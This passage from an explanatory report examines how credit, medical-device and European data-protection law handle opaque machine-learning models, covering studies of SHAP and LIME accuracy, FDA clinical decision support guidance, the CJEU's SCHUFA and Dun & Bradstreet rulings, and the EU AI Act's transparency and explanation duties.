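The duty to explain works for opaque models only if post-hoc tools identify the right factors. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, worked with FinRegLab to test whether they do. They trained a logistic regression (the usual basis for scorecards), a small neural network, a boosted-tree model and a large neural network on US credit records from 2009 to 2017. The last two models used hundreds of factors. For each of 3,000 applicants whom the boosted trees would have refused, five companies that sell explanation tools each named four factors behind the refusal. The team did the same with four publicly available versions of SHAP and LIME.

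Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the team had to check the named factors indirectly. For each refused applicant, it looked for another person who closely matched her on the four named factors. If those factors drove the refusal, the model should refuse that person too. The team also counted how many of the four factors two tools had in common.

| How the tool chose four factors | Lookalikes approved: regression | Lookalikes approved: complex models | Factors shared by two such tools: regression | Factors shared by two such tools: complex models |
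|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions to risk | 9% | 4% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| LIME | 18% | 28% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| At random | 27% | 33% | – | – |

The best SHAP tools did well even on the complex models, where LIME did only slightly better than picking factors at random. LIME did better on the regression, possibly because it fits a simple straight-line model around each applicant. Some SHAP tools ranked factors by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, and did worse than the best group on complex models. Such a tool can list a factor that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her.

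A lender could therefore meet the duty with a complex model, or send thousands of poor explanations in good faith, depending on a technical choice that the law leaves to the lender. Even two good tools agreed on fewer than half of the factors in a complex model. Blattner and Spiess attribute much of the disagreement to near-duplicates, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late, which a lender would merge under one reason code. But when they grouped the factors under 14 headings, the overlap rose only from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four.

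The credit bureau hid many of the factors' names, so the study team couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns factors into the phrases that applicants read. The team designed the study to evaluate explanation tools, not to measure what lenders would gain from inherently interpretable models. Blattner and Spiess caution against reading their results as a case against complexity.

### Did the duty make models simpler?

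Lenders have adopted complex models. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) reports that by July 2023 lenders were using machine learning models to decide hundreds of thousands of credit applications a week. An earlier FinRegLab market study found that these models were most established in credit cards and unsecured personal loans.

But lenders often restrict these models. According to the 2026 account from large banks, logistic regression remains common. Some lenders rely almost entirely on severe limits to complexity, such as caps on the depth of each tree or the number of inputs, but most combine such limits with post-hoc tools. Banks generally don't use generative AI, or models that keep updating themselves, to decide on loans, because they think they can't manage the risks.

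One common restriction is monotonicity, which means that increasing a factor can move the predicted risk in only one direction. Without it, a model might learn that people who use a moderate share of their card limits are safer than people who use almost none or nearly all. That may well be true, but a refusal letter that listed "share of card limits in use" would leave the applicant unsure whether to borrow more or less. If the model were restricted so that predicted risk could only rise with card use, the applicant would know that the letter meant borrowing less.

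There is some evidence that lenders chose these designs with explanation in mind. Blattner and Spiess report that developers may work backwards from the transparency they need, and that many lenders delayed or limited their use of machine learning because they weren't sure it could meet the rules. Experian's *Machine Learning for Real-World Credit Risk* (2018) predicted that US regulators would accept boosted trees sooner than neural networks because people can explain trees. Experian is a credit bureau that sells credit models, so its prediction was partly a sales pitch, but it shows what a seller thought lenders were worried about.

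The Federalist Society piece takes the opposite view, that the notice rules apply in the same way to every type of model and that even the most intractable one can satisfy them. Yet it also argues that every factor should be monotonic, moving the rating in only one direction as it increases, so that people can learn how to improve their rating. It would require this even where a curve with a peak would fit the data better. The piece thus derives a restriction on the form of the model from the purposes of the Act.

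Comparing banks with other lenders suggests that supervision did more than the duty to explain refusals to keep banks' models small. The Act covers every lender, so if the duty were the main cause, other lenders should favour small models as much as banks do. According to FinRegLab, though, they may be more likely to use models with thousands of inputs. Banks are supervised more closely, and supervisors expect them to validate their models and show that the relationships in them make sense. Banks also give commercial reasons for keeping models small. A model with too many inputs may fit old data and fail on new applicants, and someone has to monitor the quality of every input. The comparison is rough, since regulators may enforce the duty less strictly outside banking.

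The duty also did not produce models that are transparent by construction. A boosted-tree model can contain thousands of trees, and it stays opaque even if each tree is shallow and each factor can move the score in only one direction. Such restrictions make explanations easier to produce and harder to misread, but a mandate for transparency by construction would require more.

### Do the letters help applicants?

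A refusal letter is most likely to help when the lender has made a mistake. Someone who has never missed a payment and reads "delinquent credit obligations" knows that something is wrong and where to look. This works with any type of model if the mistake is among the few reasons listed. That is less certain with a complex model, which may spread the effect of one wrong entry over many related factors.

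The refusal letters are less useful as advice. When Blattner and Spiess improved the four factors that the best SHAP tools had named for the complex models, only 13% of the refused applicants qualified. Many had been far from the cut-off, and each of the hundreds of factors had little weight.

The team also asked companies to design a realistic route to approval within a year for each applicant.

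| Model | Average number of changes proposed | Applicants approved after the changes | Changes larger than any seen in a year of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Boosted trees | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

No one could follow a letter with 62 instructions. The regression did much better, which supports those who want simpler models, but more than a quarter of the changes proposed for it were also unrealistic. For about a third of applicants, the route to approval shared no factors with the reasons for refusal. This can happen because the true reason for a refusal may be an old default, when the only thing the applicant can do is pay down credit card debt.

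The study only tested data, so no applicant read a letter or acted on one. Real letters may work less well, because lenders can leave out how each factor counted. American Express once told a customer that it had cut his credit limit because other people who used their cards at places where he had recently shopped had repaid badly. It didn't name the shops, and he could do nothing about other people's debts. Congress could deal with part of this problem by requiring lenders to state whether each factor helped or hurt the applicant, and by how much, whatever model they use. For complex models, those figures would still depend on the explanation method and comparison group the lender chose.

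## Why do medical device regulators accept opaque models?

A lender has to give reasons for its decisions, but a company that sells medical software in the United States has to show that its product is safe and works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has no rule about what type of model a device can use. Transparency matters legally mainly because of one exemption, which covers software whose advice a doctor can check. Even software with an opaque model can qualify if its maker discloses enough about it.

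### What a company has to show

The FDA judges a device against its intended use, meaning what it does, for which patients, and who operates it. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans for a radiologist to examine. It tests the software on 1,000 scans kept out of the training data, 100 of which show a confirmed tumour. The software marks 92 of those 100 scans (92%) and correctly leaves 855 of the other 900 unmarked (95%). The company can calculate both percentages without knowing how the model reached its answers.

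According to an FDA statement quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, the agency reviews a device's overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the study was diverse enough for the intended use. High accuracy on one hospital's patients might not be enough.

Most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 such clearances among 1,247 AI devices, or 96%. Once the FDA has cleared one opaque model, a rival can use it as the comparison for its own device. Neither company has to find out whether an interpretable model would have done as well.

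The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and radiology accounted for 76% of them, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* reports that none of the devices used generative AI or a large language model. The FDA's list gives each device's name, maker and medical specialty but not its type of model, so it doesn't show how many use deep learning. The share is probably large, since deep neural networks are now the usual tool for analysing images.

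The FDA's advice on transparency is about what makers tell people. In June 2024 it published guiding principles with the Canadian and British regulators, titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. The principles define transparency as clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", logic. The qualification allows for makers who can't supply the logic. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It asks companies to describe the model and its data, report results for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor performance after release. Both documents are nonbinding, and neither calls for an interpretable model.

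### The exemption for advice a doctor can check

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It covers clinical decision support, which is software that helps health professionals choose tests, diagnoses or treatments. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria. To escape regulation as a device, the software must:

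1. not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a sensor or laboratory instrument;
2. work from medical information, such as diagnoses, test results and published studies;
3. give recommendations to a health professional, without replacing that person's judgement;
4. enable the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

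The guidance describes two programs that do similar jobs, but only one is exempt. The exempt program is for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. It takes a patient's age and average number of steps per day and lists follow-up options, such as an office visit, a chest scan or a breathing test. The doctor can see which inputs the software used, when they were measured, and a plain-language summary of how the algorithm analyses them. The software also compares the patient with similar people in its database and warns if several days of step counts are missing.

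The other example is software that lists follow-up options after a mammogram. It analyzes the radiologist's written report and the patient's records but not the image itself, so it passes the first criterion. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and describes its purpose, users and overall performance. But the doctor can't tell which facts it took from the records, whether the training patients resembled her own, or which variables most influenced the recommendations. The software therefore fails the fourth criterion, which makes it a device.

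To qualify for the exemption, the maker of the mammogram software would have to fill those three gaps, but it could do so without replacing the model. It could list the inputs, describe the training and test data, and use a post-hoc tool such as SHAP to name the main variables for each patient. As with credit refusals, the guidance sets no test of whether the model actually relied on those variables.

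In the FDA's 2022 public webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software*, Brendan O'Leary, then acting director of the agency's digital health centre, said that even algorithms based on deep neural networks can meet the criteria. He described the guidance as a roadmap for developers who want their algorithms to do so.

The criterion therefore encourages disclosure. A company that won't reveal its software's inputs or data has to comply with the rules for devices, which can mean preparing a submission and waiting for clearance. Revealing them can avoid that work. But the criterion doesn't mandate an architecture, since a company may use a black box whether or not it discloses this information.

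The exemption also treats the doctor's ability to check the advice as a substitute for the regulator's own check. That is a lot to ask of doctors, since the FDA itself warns of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. In the experiments with flat prices, seeing the model's workings didn't help people correct its worst mistake, and the exemption depends on doctors doing better.

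### What changed in 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance narrowed the exemption. The law firm McDermott, in *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, said it would bring many previously exempt products under the agency's oversight. On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance with a looser version, which it reissued with a small correction on 29 January. The commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

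The table compares the new guidance with the 2022 text, as transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a single recommendation or a risk score | A device | Still a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Software for urgent decisions | A device | A device |
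| What the maker should disclose about the algorithm | A summary of its "logic or methods" | A summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods |
| Information about the patient that the software may use | What clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also information they discuss less often, if accepted sources support its relevance |

The third row matters most for transparency. In 2022 the FDA recommended that makers summarise the logic or methods, but the new guidance lists this as one possible way to describe the general approach. It adds that the description should be enough for the intended user to understand the basis of the recommendation. The change leaves more to the maker's judgement, and no official reviews the description in advance if the maker decides that its product is exempt.

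Urgent decisions stay outside the exemption because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review the software's recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", but the agency has given examples. According to the FDA's slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency would not regulate a tool that predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same tool if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

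The seizure score shows how loosely these rules depend on transparency. A program that read the EEG itself would be a device, however simple its formula, because it would analyse a signal. Suppose instead that a neurologist reads the EEG and enters the findings, and the program only adds up the points. The inputs would probably count as medical information, and anyone could check the sum. But the result is a risk score for critically ill patients that helps doctors decide how long to monitor them over the next day. The FDA might well call that time-critical and treat the program as a device. The program's best chance of avoiding regulation would be a separate policy, which an official described at the 2022 webinar, of not enforcing the rules against simple calculations that doctors routinely use. A neural network that ranks asthma drugs, however, could be exempt if its maker disclosed enough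 about it.

### A disclosure rule that is about to end

Another federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes, and Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that more than 96% of hospitals use it.

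Under ONC's (2024) new certification requirements for decision support, any certified program that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis warning, had to give users 31 facts about it from January 2025. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes these "model cards", which included who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks, but the requirements didn't restrict the type of model they could use.

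On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised a rule that ends both requirements on 28 December. It had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it still removed the model cards. The agency gave three reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule.

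Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards. Some replied that the main readers were the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety, not doctors at the bedside. That seems right, since those staff have time to look for faults. The agency's third reason is also weak for software that is exempt from FDA review. A hospital that wants the 31 facts from January will have to ask for them in its contracts, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get them.

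### False comfort, or the wrong kind of model?

Some researchers think regulators are right not to demand explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss a model that detects pneumonia on a chest X-ray and highlights part of the lung. The highlighting shows the doctor which area influenced the result, but not which feature of that area mattered. It might have been cloudy lung tissue, the outline of the heart, or a texture produced by the X-ray machine. A doctor who sees a plausible area highlighted will tend to assume that the model reasoned as she would. The researchers recommend using explanations to help developers and auditors study a system, and relying on thorough testing of the model for decisions about individual patients.

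In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations can make doctors feel they understand a model when they don't, and that two similar patients may receive quite different explanations. They want regulators such as the FDA to focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where necessary. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) found that highlighted X-rays didn't help hospital clinicians recognise a biased model.

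Rudin agrees with nearly all of this criticism but concludes that developers should build interpretable models instead, for images as well as tabular data. Her main evidence on images is the prototype network, which identified birds about as accurately as ordinary networks.

The disagreement is thus largely about whether interpretable models work well enough on medical scans. Results on birds are weak evidence for that, because a small loss of accuracy matters far more when looking for cancer than when naming a sparrow. A prototype network also has a milder form of the problem that Ghassemi and colleagues describe. It can correctly show that it matched one patch of a scan with a patch from an earlier patient's scan, but the doctor still has to guess whether the match was based on shape, brightness or texture.

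Rudin's proposal to the Senate covered only tabular data, so it would not cover most of the devices on the FDA's list. The exemption also gives makers of imaging software no incentive to make it transparent, since any software that analyses an image counts as a device. A duty to compare opaque models with transparent ones and publish the results would be more useful here, because it would show how much accuracy, if any, patients would lose with transparent models.

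### What medicine can measure and lenders can't

The best reason for treating medicine differently from credit is that a company can measure a medical device's results before release. It can test the software on old scans with known diagnoses. It can also run a trial comparing patients treated with and without the software. A bank can test its model on past borrowers, but it never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. To learn that, it would have to lend to people it expects to default.

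In practice, companies rarely measure whether patients do better. IntuitionLabs cites a study of 691 AI devices in which 1.6% reported a randomised trial and fewer than 1% reported patient outcomes. Accuracy on stored cases is useful evidence, but it can't show whether doctors follow the software when it is wrong, or whether finding more tumours saves lives. Most of these devices therefore lack the evidence that the comparison with aspirin assumed.

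Hospitals and insurers can also learn a lot about a model after its release by keeping records. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests the software hadn't. People could discover this without understanding the model because someone counted the reversals and published the number.

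## Does European law give a right to an explanation, and would it demand a simpler model?

In the European Union, the duty to explain extends beyond credit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers nearly every organisation that handles information about people in the EU. For years lawyers disagreed about whether it entitles anyone to an explanation of a computer's decision, because the word "explanation" appears only in a non-binding part of the law. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people do have that right. The ruling doesn't require an interpretable model, and a company that uses one can still break the law by explaining it badly.

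### The words in dispute

The argument turned on a few provisions.

| Provision | What it contains | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22(1) | A right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects | Yes |
| Article 22(2) | Exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents | Yes |
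| Article 22(3) | In contract and consent cases, a right at least to human intervention, to give one's point of view and to contest the decision | Yes |
| Articles 13 and 14 | A duty to tell people about such decisions when obtaining their data, with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the envisaged consequences | Yes |
| Article 15 | The same information for anyone who asks | Yes |
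| Recital 71 | Safeguards that should include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" | No |

A recital is an introductory paragraph that sets out a law's purpose. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a duty by itself. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers. If a bank employee seriously considers the application before refusing it, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply.

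### Three readings of the same text

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman started the argument with a 2016 workshop paper, published the next year as *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They based the right mainly on the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". In their view, a company can explain an algorithm only if people can understand the trained model, and an adequate explanation must at least show how the inputs relate to the predictions. If they were right, the GDPR would push companies towards simpler models, since that relationship is much easier to show for a short linear formula than for a deep neural network.

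Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that people are entitled to a general account of how a system works, but have no binding right to the reasons for a particular decision. Article 22(3) lists three safeguards, and an explanation isn't one of them. The European Parliament's 2014 draft had included it, but negotiators moved it to Recital 71, so the omission looks deliberate.

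Wachter and colleagues dealt with the other articles by looking at timing. A company has to provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when it obtains the data, before it has decided anything, so that information can't include the reasons for a decision. Article 15 applies at any time, but it uses the same words, including "envisaged" consequences, which are ones that haven't happened yet. They concluded that Article 15 also covers only information about the system in general.

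Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person affected, who usually has no technical training, and must help her use her other rights. She can't sensibly contest a refusal without knowing what it was based on. They also doubted that a general account of a model can be separated from the reasons for a particular decision. If a model always gives the same output for the same inputs, a complete account of it, together with her own data, contains the reason for her result.

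That last argument is much more useful with some models than with others. A patient with the seizure score's table and her own EEG findings can work out exactly why her risk is 50%. An applicant given a complete account of several hundred decision trees could never find the reason for her refusal, even though the account contains it in principle.

Wachter and colleagues explained better how the negotiators arrived at the text, but Selbst and Powles were better on its purpose, which EU judges give a lot of weight.

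### The smallest change that would have helped

Wachter and Mittelstadt then joined the computer scientist Chris Russell to propose that companies give counterfactual explanations whether or not the law required them. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018) recommends telling people the smallest change in their circumstances that would have led to a different result. The three wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and thought people could do all of these without knowing how the model works internally.

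A computer can search for the change. If *x* stands for the applicant's data, it looks for altered data *x′* that minimise

λ × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *f* is the model and *y′* is the score she needs. The first part is large when the model's score for the altered data is far from *y′*, and the computer raises λ until that score reaches *y′* or comes close enough. The second part, *d*, measures how far the altered data are from her real data. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by the amount that factor typically varies from person to person, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two factors.

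The woman in the earlier example earns $25,000 and owes $12,000, and would have qualified with $5,000 more income or $3,000 less debt. If incomes typically vary by $10,000 and debts by $4,000, the change in income has a distance of 0.5 and the change in debt a distance of 0.75, so the lender tells her that her income was too low. If debts typically varied by $8,000, the change in debt would have a distance of only 0.375, and the lender would tell her that her debts were too high, even though the model and her finances were the same.

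Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, which reduces this problem, but even several counterfactuals don't show her the whole rule. If the bank has wrongly recorded a missed payment, a letter about her income gives her no reason to check her payment record.

### When a score counts as a decision

Many lenders buy their scores, so the company that decides on a loan may not know how the model works. The CJEU dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, after Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA for information, the agency disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

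SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. This would have left a gap in the law, because the bank would have had to explain logic it didn't have, while SCHUFA, which had the logic, would have had no duty to explain it to the applicant. The CJEU rejected the argument, the National Law Review reports, and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

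Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency therefore has to comply with Article 22 itself. The CJEU also read Article 22(1) as a ban with exceptions, so the ban applies even if nobody objects to the decision. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

"Draws strongly" is open to interpretation. A lender that rejects everyone below a cut-off score clearly draws strongly on the score, but a lender whose staff read each file and sometimes lend to people with poor scores may not. A company can therefore avoid the duty to explain by involving people more in its decisions, without making its model any simpler.

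### A formula is not an explanation

A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led the CJEU to consider what an explanation must contain. An Austrian operator rejected a customer because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, rated her a bad risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", but the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

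Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and in 2019 a federal court agreed that it had broken the law. The agency sent nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that it had already done enough. The customer sued again. The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should hand over, and the expert listed:

- her personal data that went into the score;
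- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency gave her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. For a points system, such a list would come close to publishing the model.

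The CJEU ruled that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Like Selbst and Powles, the court relied on the law's purpose, reasoning that people can't effectively use their right to contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The court used Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, so it no longer mattered much that Article 22(3) doesn't mention an explanation.

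But the CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list as the standard. An explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the CJEU held that a company can't meet this requirement by merely sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail. The company must make clear which of the person's data it used, and it can't use its model's complexity as an excuse. The Vienna court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result, which is very close to a counterfactual explanation.

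The mortgage lender's two models illustrate this. The verdicts in the table come from applying the ruling to invented cases, so a court might disagree with them.

| Model | What the bank sends | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Several hundred trees | The complete code | No, because she can't understand it |
| Several hundred trees | A SHAP list that doesn't match the model | No, because it doesn't describe the procedure actually applied |
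| Several hundred trees | The data it used, and accurate examples of changes that would have led to approval | Probably |
| Short rules | The rules in computer code, without her data | Probably not |
| Short rules | The clause that applied to her, in plain words, and the data it used | Almost certainly |

An interpretable model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for compliance, but it makes complying easier because the bank can copy the explanation from the model and be sure it is correct.

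The words "actually applied" help answer Rudin's complaint that the GDPR doesn't make clear whether an explanation has to be faithful. A bank whose explanations are wrong for one applicant in ten now has a legal problem with those applicants. But the reference to changed data gives owners of black boxes a way to avoid that problem, because a counterfactual can be true however complicated the model is. The CJEU also didn't say how a company should choose among the many true counterfactuals.

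### Secrets and checking

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company that objects on this ground must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a business secret. A European court has to weigh both sides' interests in each case, unlike the Pennsylvania court that started from the vendor's interests and refused to let outside scientists review DNA software.

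The person affected may still have to trust an official's word that the explanation is correct. If the official decides the formula should stay secret, that person will have only the company's summary and no way to test it. An interpretable model would help most in such cases, provided the bank also published it.

She can find a wrong entry in her file without the formula, though. Article 15 entitles her to see her personal data and check that they are correct, a right the CJEU distinguished from the right to an explanation. If the bank has wrongly recorded a missed payment, she can find the error this way even if the model is opaque. The explanation then helps her judge whether the error affected the result.

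Data protection law therefore regulates what a company tells people, not the form of its model. European courts have gone further for some government uses of algorithms, notably in the CJEU's 2022 ruling on airline passenger data and a 2018 French constitutional decision.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, recruitment or deciding on public benefits. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, including many medical devices.

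Article 13 of the Act sets a performance standard for transparency, not a design standard, although it is the article that sounds most like a mandate for a particular architecture. Developers must design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately, but the Act doesn't define "sufficiently". A deployer is the organisation using the system, such as a bank. The developer must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

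Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override or stop it, and interpret its output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". That wording would make little sense if every high-risk model had to be readable without such tools. A bank could plausibly comply by giving its loan officers a black-box model with a good SHAP display and some training.

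The Act may treat two identical rule lists differently. It isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a list of three rules that a credit officer wrote. If a computer had learned the same three rules from past loans, as in Rudin's method, the list would probably be a high-risk AI system. So the Act gives lenders a small reason to write rules by hand, but no clear reason to prefer an interpretable learned model to an opaque one.

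If a deployer relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that significantly harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 of the AI Act lets that person ask for an explanation of "the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions in which a human has the final say. For example, if a loan officer considered a woman's AI-generated score and refused her a loan, she could learn how much the score counted and why the officer refused her.

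She might not learn how the model arrived at the score. Article 86 concerns the decision and the system's part in it, so it does even less than the CJEU's ruling to push developers toward a simpler model. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product. A patient whose scan was analysed by an AI medical device would therefore usually need another legal basis for an explanation.

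None of these duties has yet been tested in practice. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them while companies waited for technical standards. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) describes the May agreement, which set dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported final approval at the end of June, and the change took effect in July. Applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027, because it depends on a system being classed as high-risk under rules that have been postponed. A lawyer might still argue that it already applies, since it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties.

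### Plans to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate package, the Digital Omnibus on data and privacy, which would amend the GDPR. Article 22 currently starts from a ban on automated decisions and lists exceptions. The Commission wanted it to allow these decisions under certain conditions instead. The campaign group EDRi (2026) opposed the change because it would move the article away from a prohibition.

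The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has resisted that part. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that the Council had dropped the new structure. An April note from the Council, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that its compromise keeps a ban with limited exceptions.

The compromise does loosen one exception. A company may automate a decision if doing so is "necessary" for a contract, and data protection authorities have read that word narrowly. A customer could therefore argue that automation isn't necessary if an employee could have made the same decision. Under the Council's recital, that would no longer be a good argument. More lenders could then lawfully automate refusals, but they would still owe each applicant an explanation under Article 15.

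Another proposed change could make explanations harder to get. People use the right of access to ask for them, and the package would let companies refuse requests made with abusive intent. A May draft by the Council of the EU (2026) would require the company to demonstrate that intent. Its examples include provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. That wording should protect an ordinary borrower who wants to know why a bank refused her a loan.

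The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* doesn't list Article 22 among the position's main changes to the GDPR. Article 22 remains as it was, because talks can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments.

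Under a recital in the Council of the EU's May draft, a controller (the company responsible for the data) choosing among equally effective automated systems "should use the less intrusive one". This has the same structure as Rudin's conditional mandate, but it concerns privacy, not opacity. If five facts about an applicant predict default as well as 500 do, the smaller model is both less intrusive and easier to follow. A lawyer could cite the recital against the larger model, but not against a black box that used the same five facts, and a recital wouldn't bind a bank by itself.

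## Has any law or regulator already restricted how models are built?

Several authorities have restricted how developers build models, but most of their rules address something narrower than opacity. Two European rulings limit self-learning systems, which can change their own rules or weightings without human review. The European Central Bank (ECB) expects banks to avoid needless complexity in the models that determine how much capital they hold. Idaho forbids secrecy in the risk tools its courts use before trial. A black box could comply with most of these rules if people reviewed its changes, its owner published it, or it clearly outperformed simpler models.

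### The French limit on self-revising algorithms

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law allowing public bodies to make more decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which can review a law before it takes effect. They argued that if an algorithm could rewrite its own rules, officials would no longer know which rules had decided a case.

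The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld this part of the law. Paragraph 70 lists three conditions for a decision that rests on an algorithm alone:

- The public body must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, describe the algorithm's main features.
- She must be able to appeal to the administration, which then can't rely on the algorithm alone. If she goes to court, the judge can demand details of how the algorithm works.
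- The algorithm must not use sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin.

Under the first condition, the public body can't let an algorithm decide alone if describing how it works would reveal certain secrets that French law protects.

Paragraph 71 requires the public body to keep enough control over the algorithm and its changes to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it handled their case. The Council concluded that no public body may rely solely on self-learning algorithms that can "themselves revise the rules they apply" without the body's control and validation.

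The limit doesn't apply to private lenders, or to an official who considers a score but makes the decision herself. The Council didn't define validation. If a model retrained itself every night and an official approved the new version each morning without testing it, a court would have to decide whether that counted as validation.

### Screening air passengers

Under a 2016 EU directive, airlines send their booking records to national police units. The police compare the records with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria", patterns that might point to terrorism or serious crime. For example, the criteria might pick out passengers on a route popular with drug traffickers who bought their tickets at the last minute and paid in cash.

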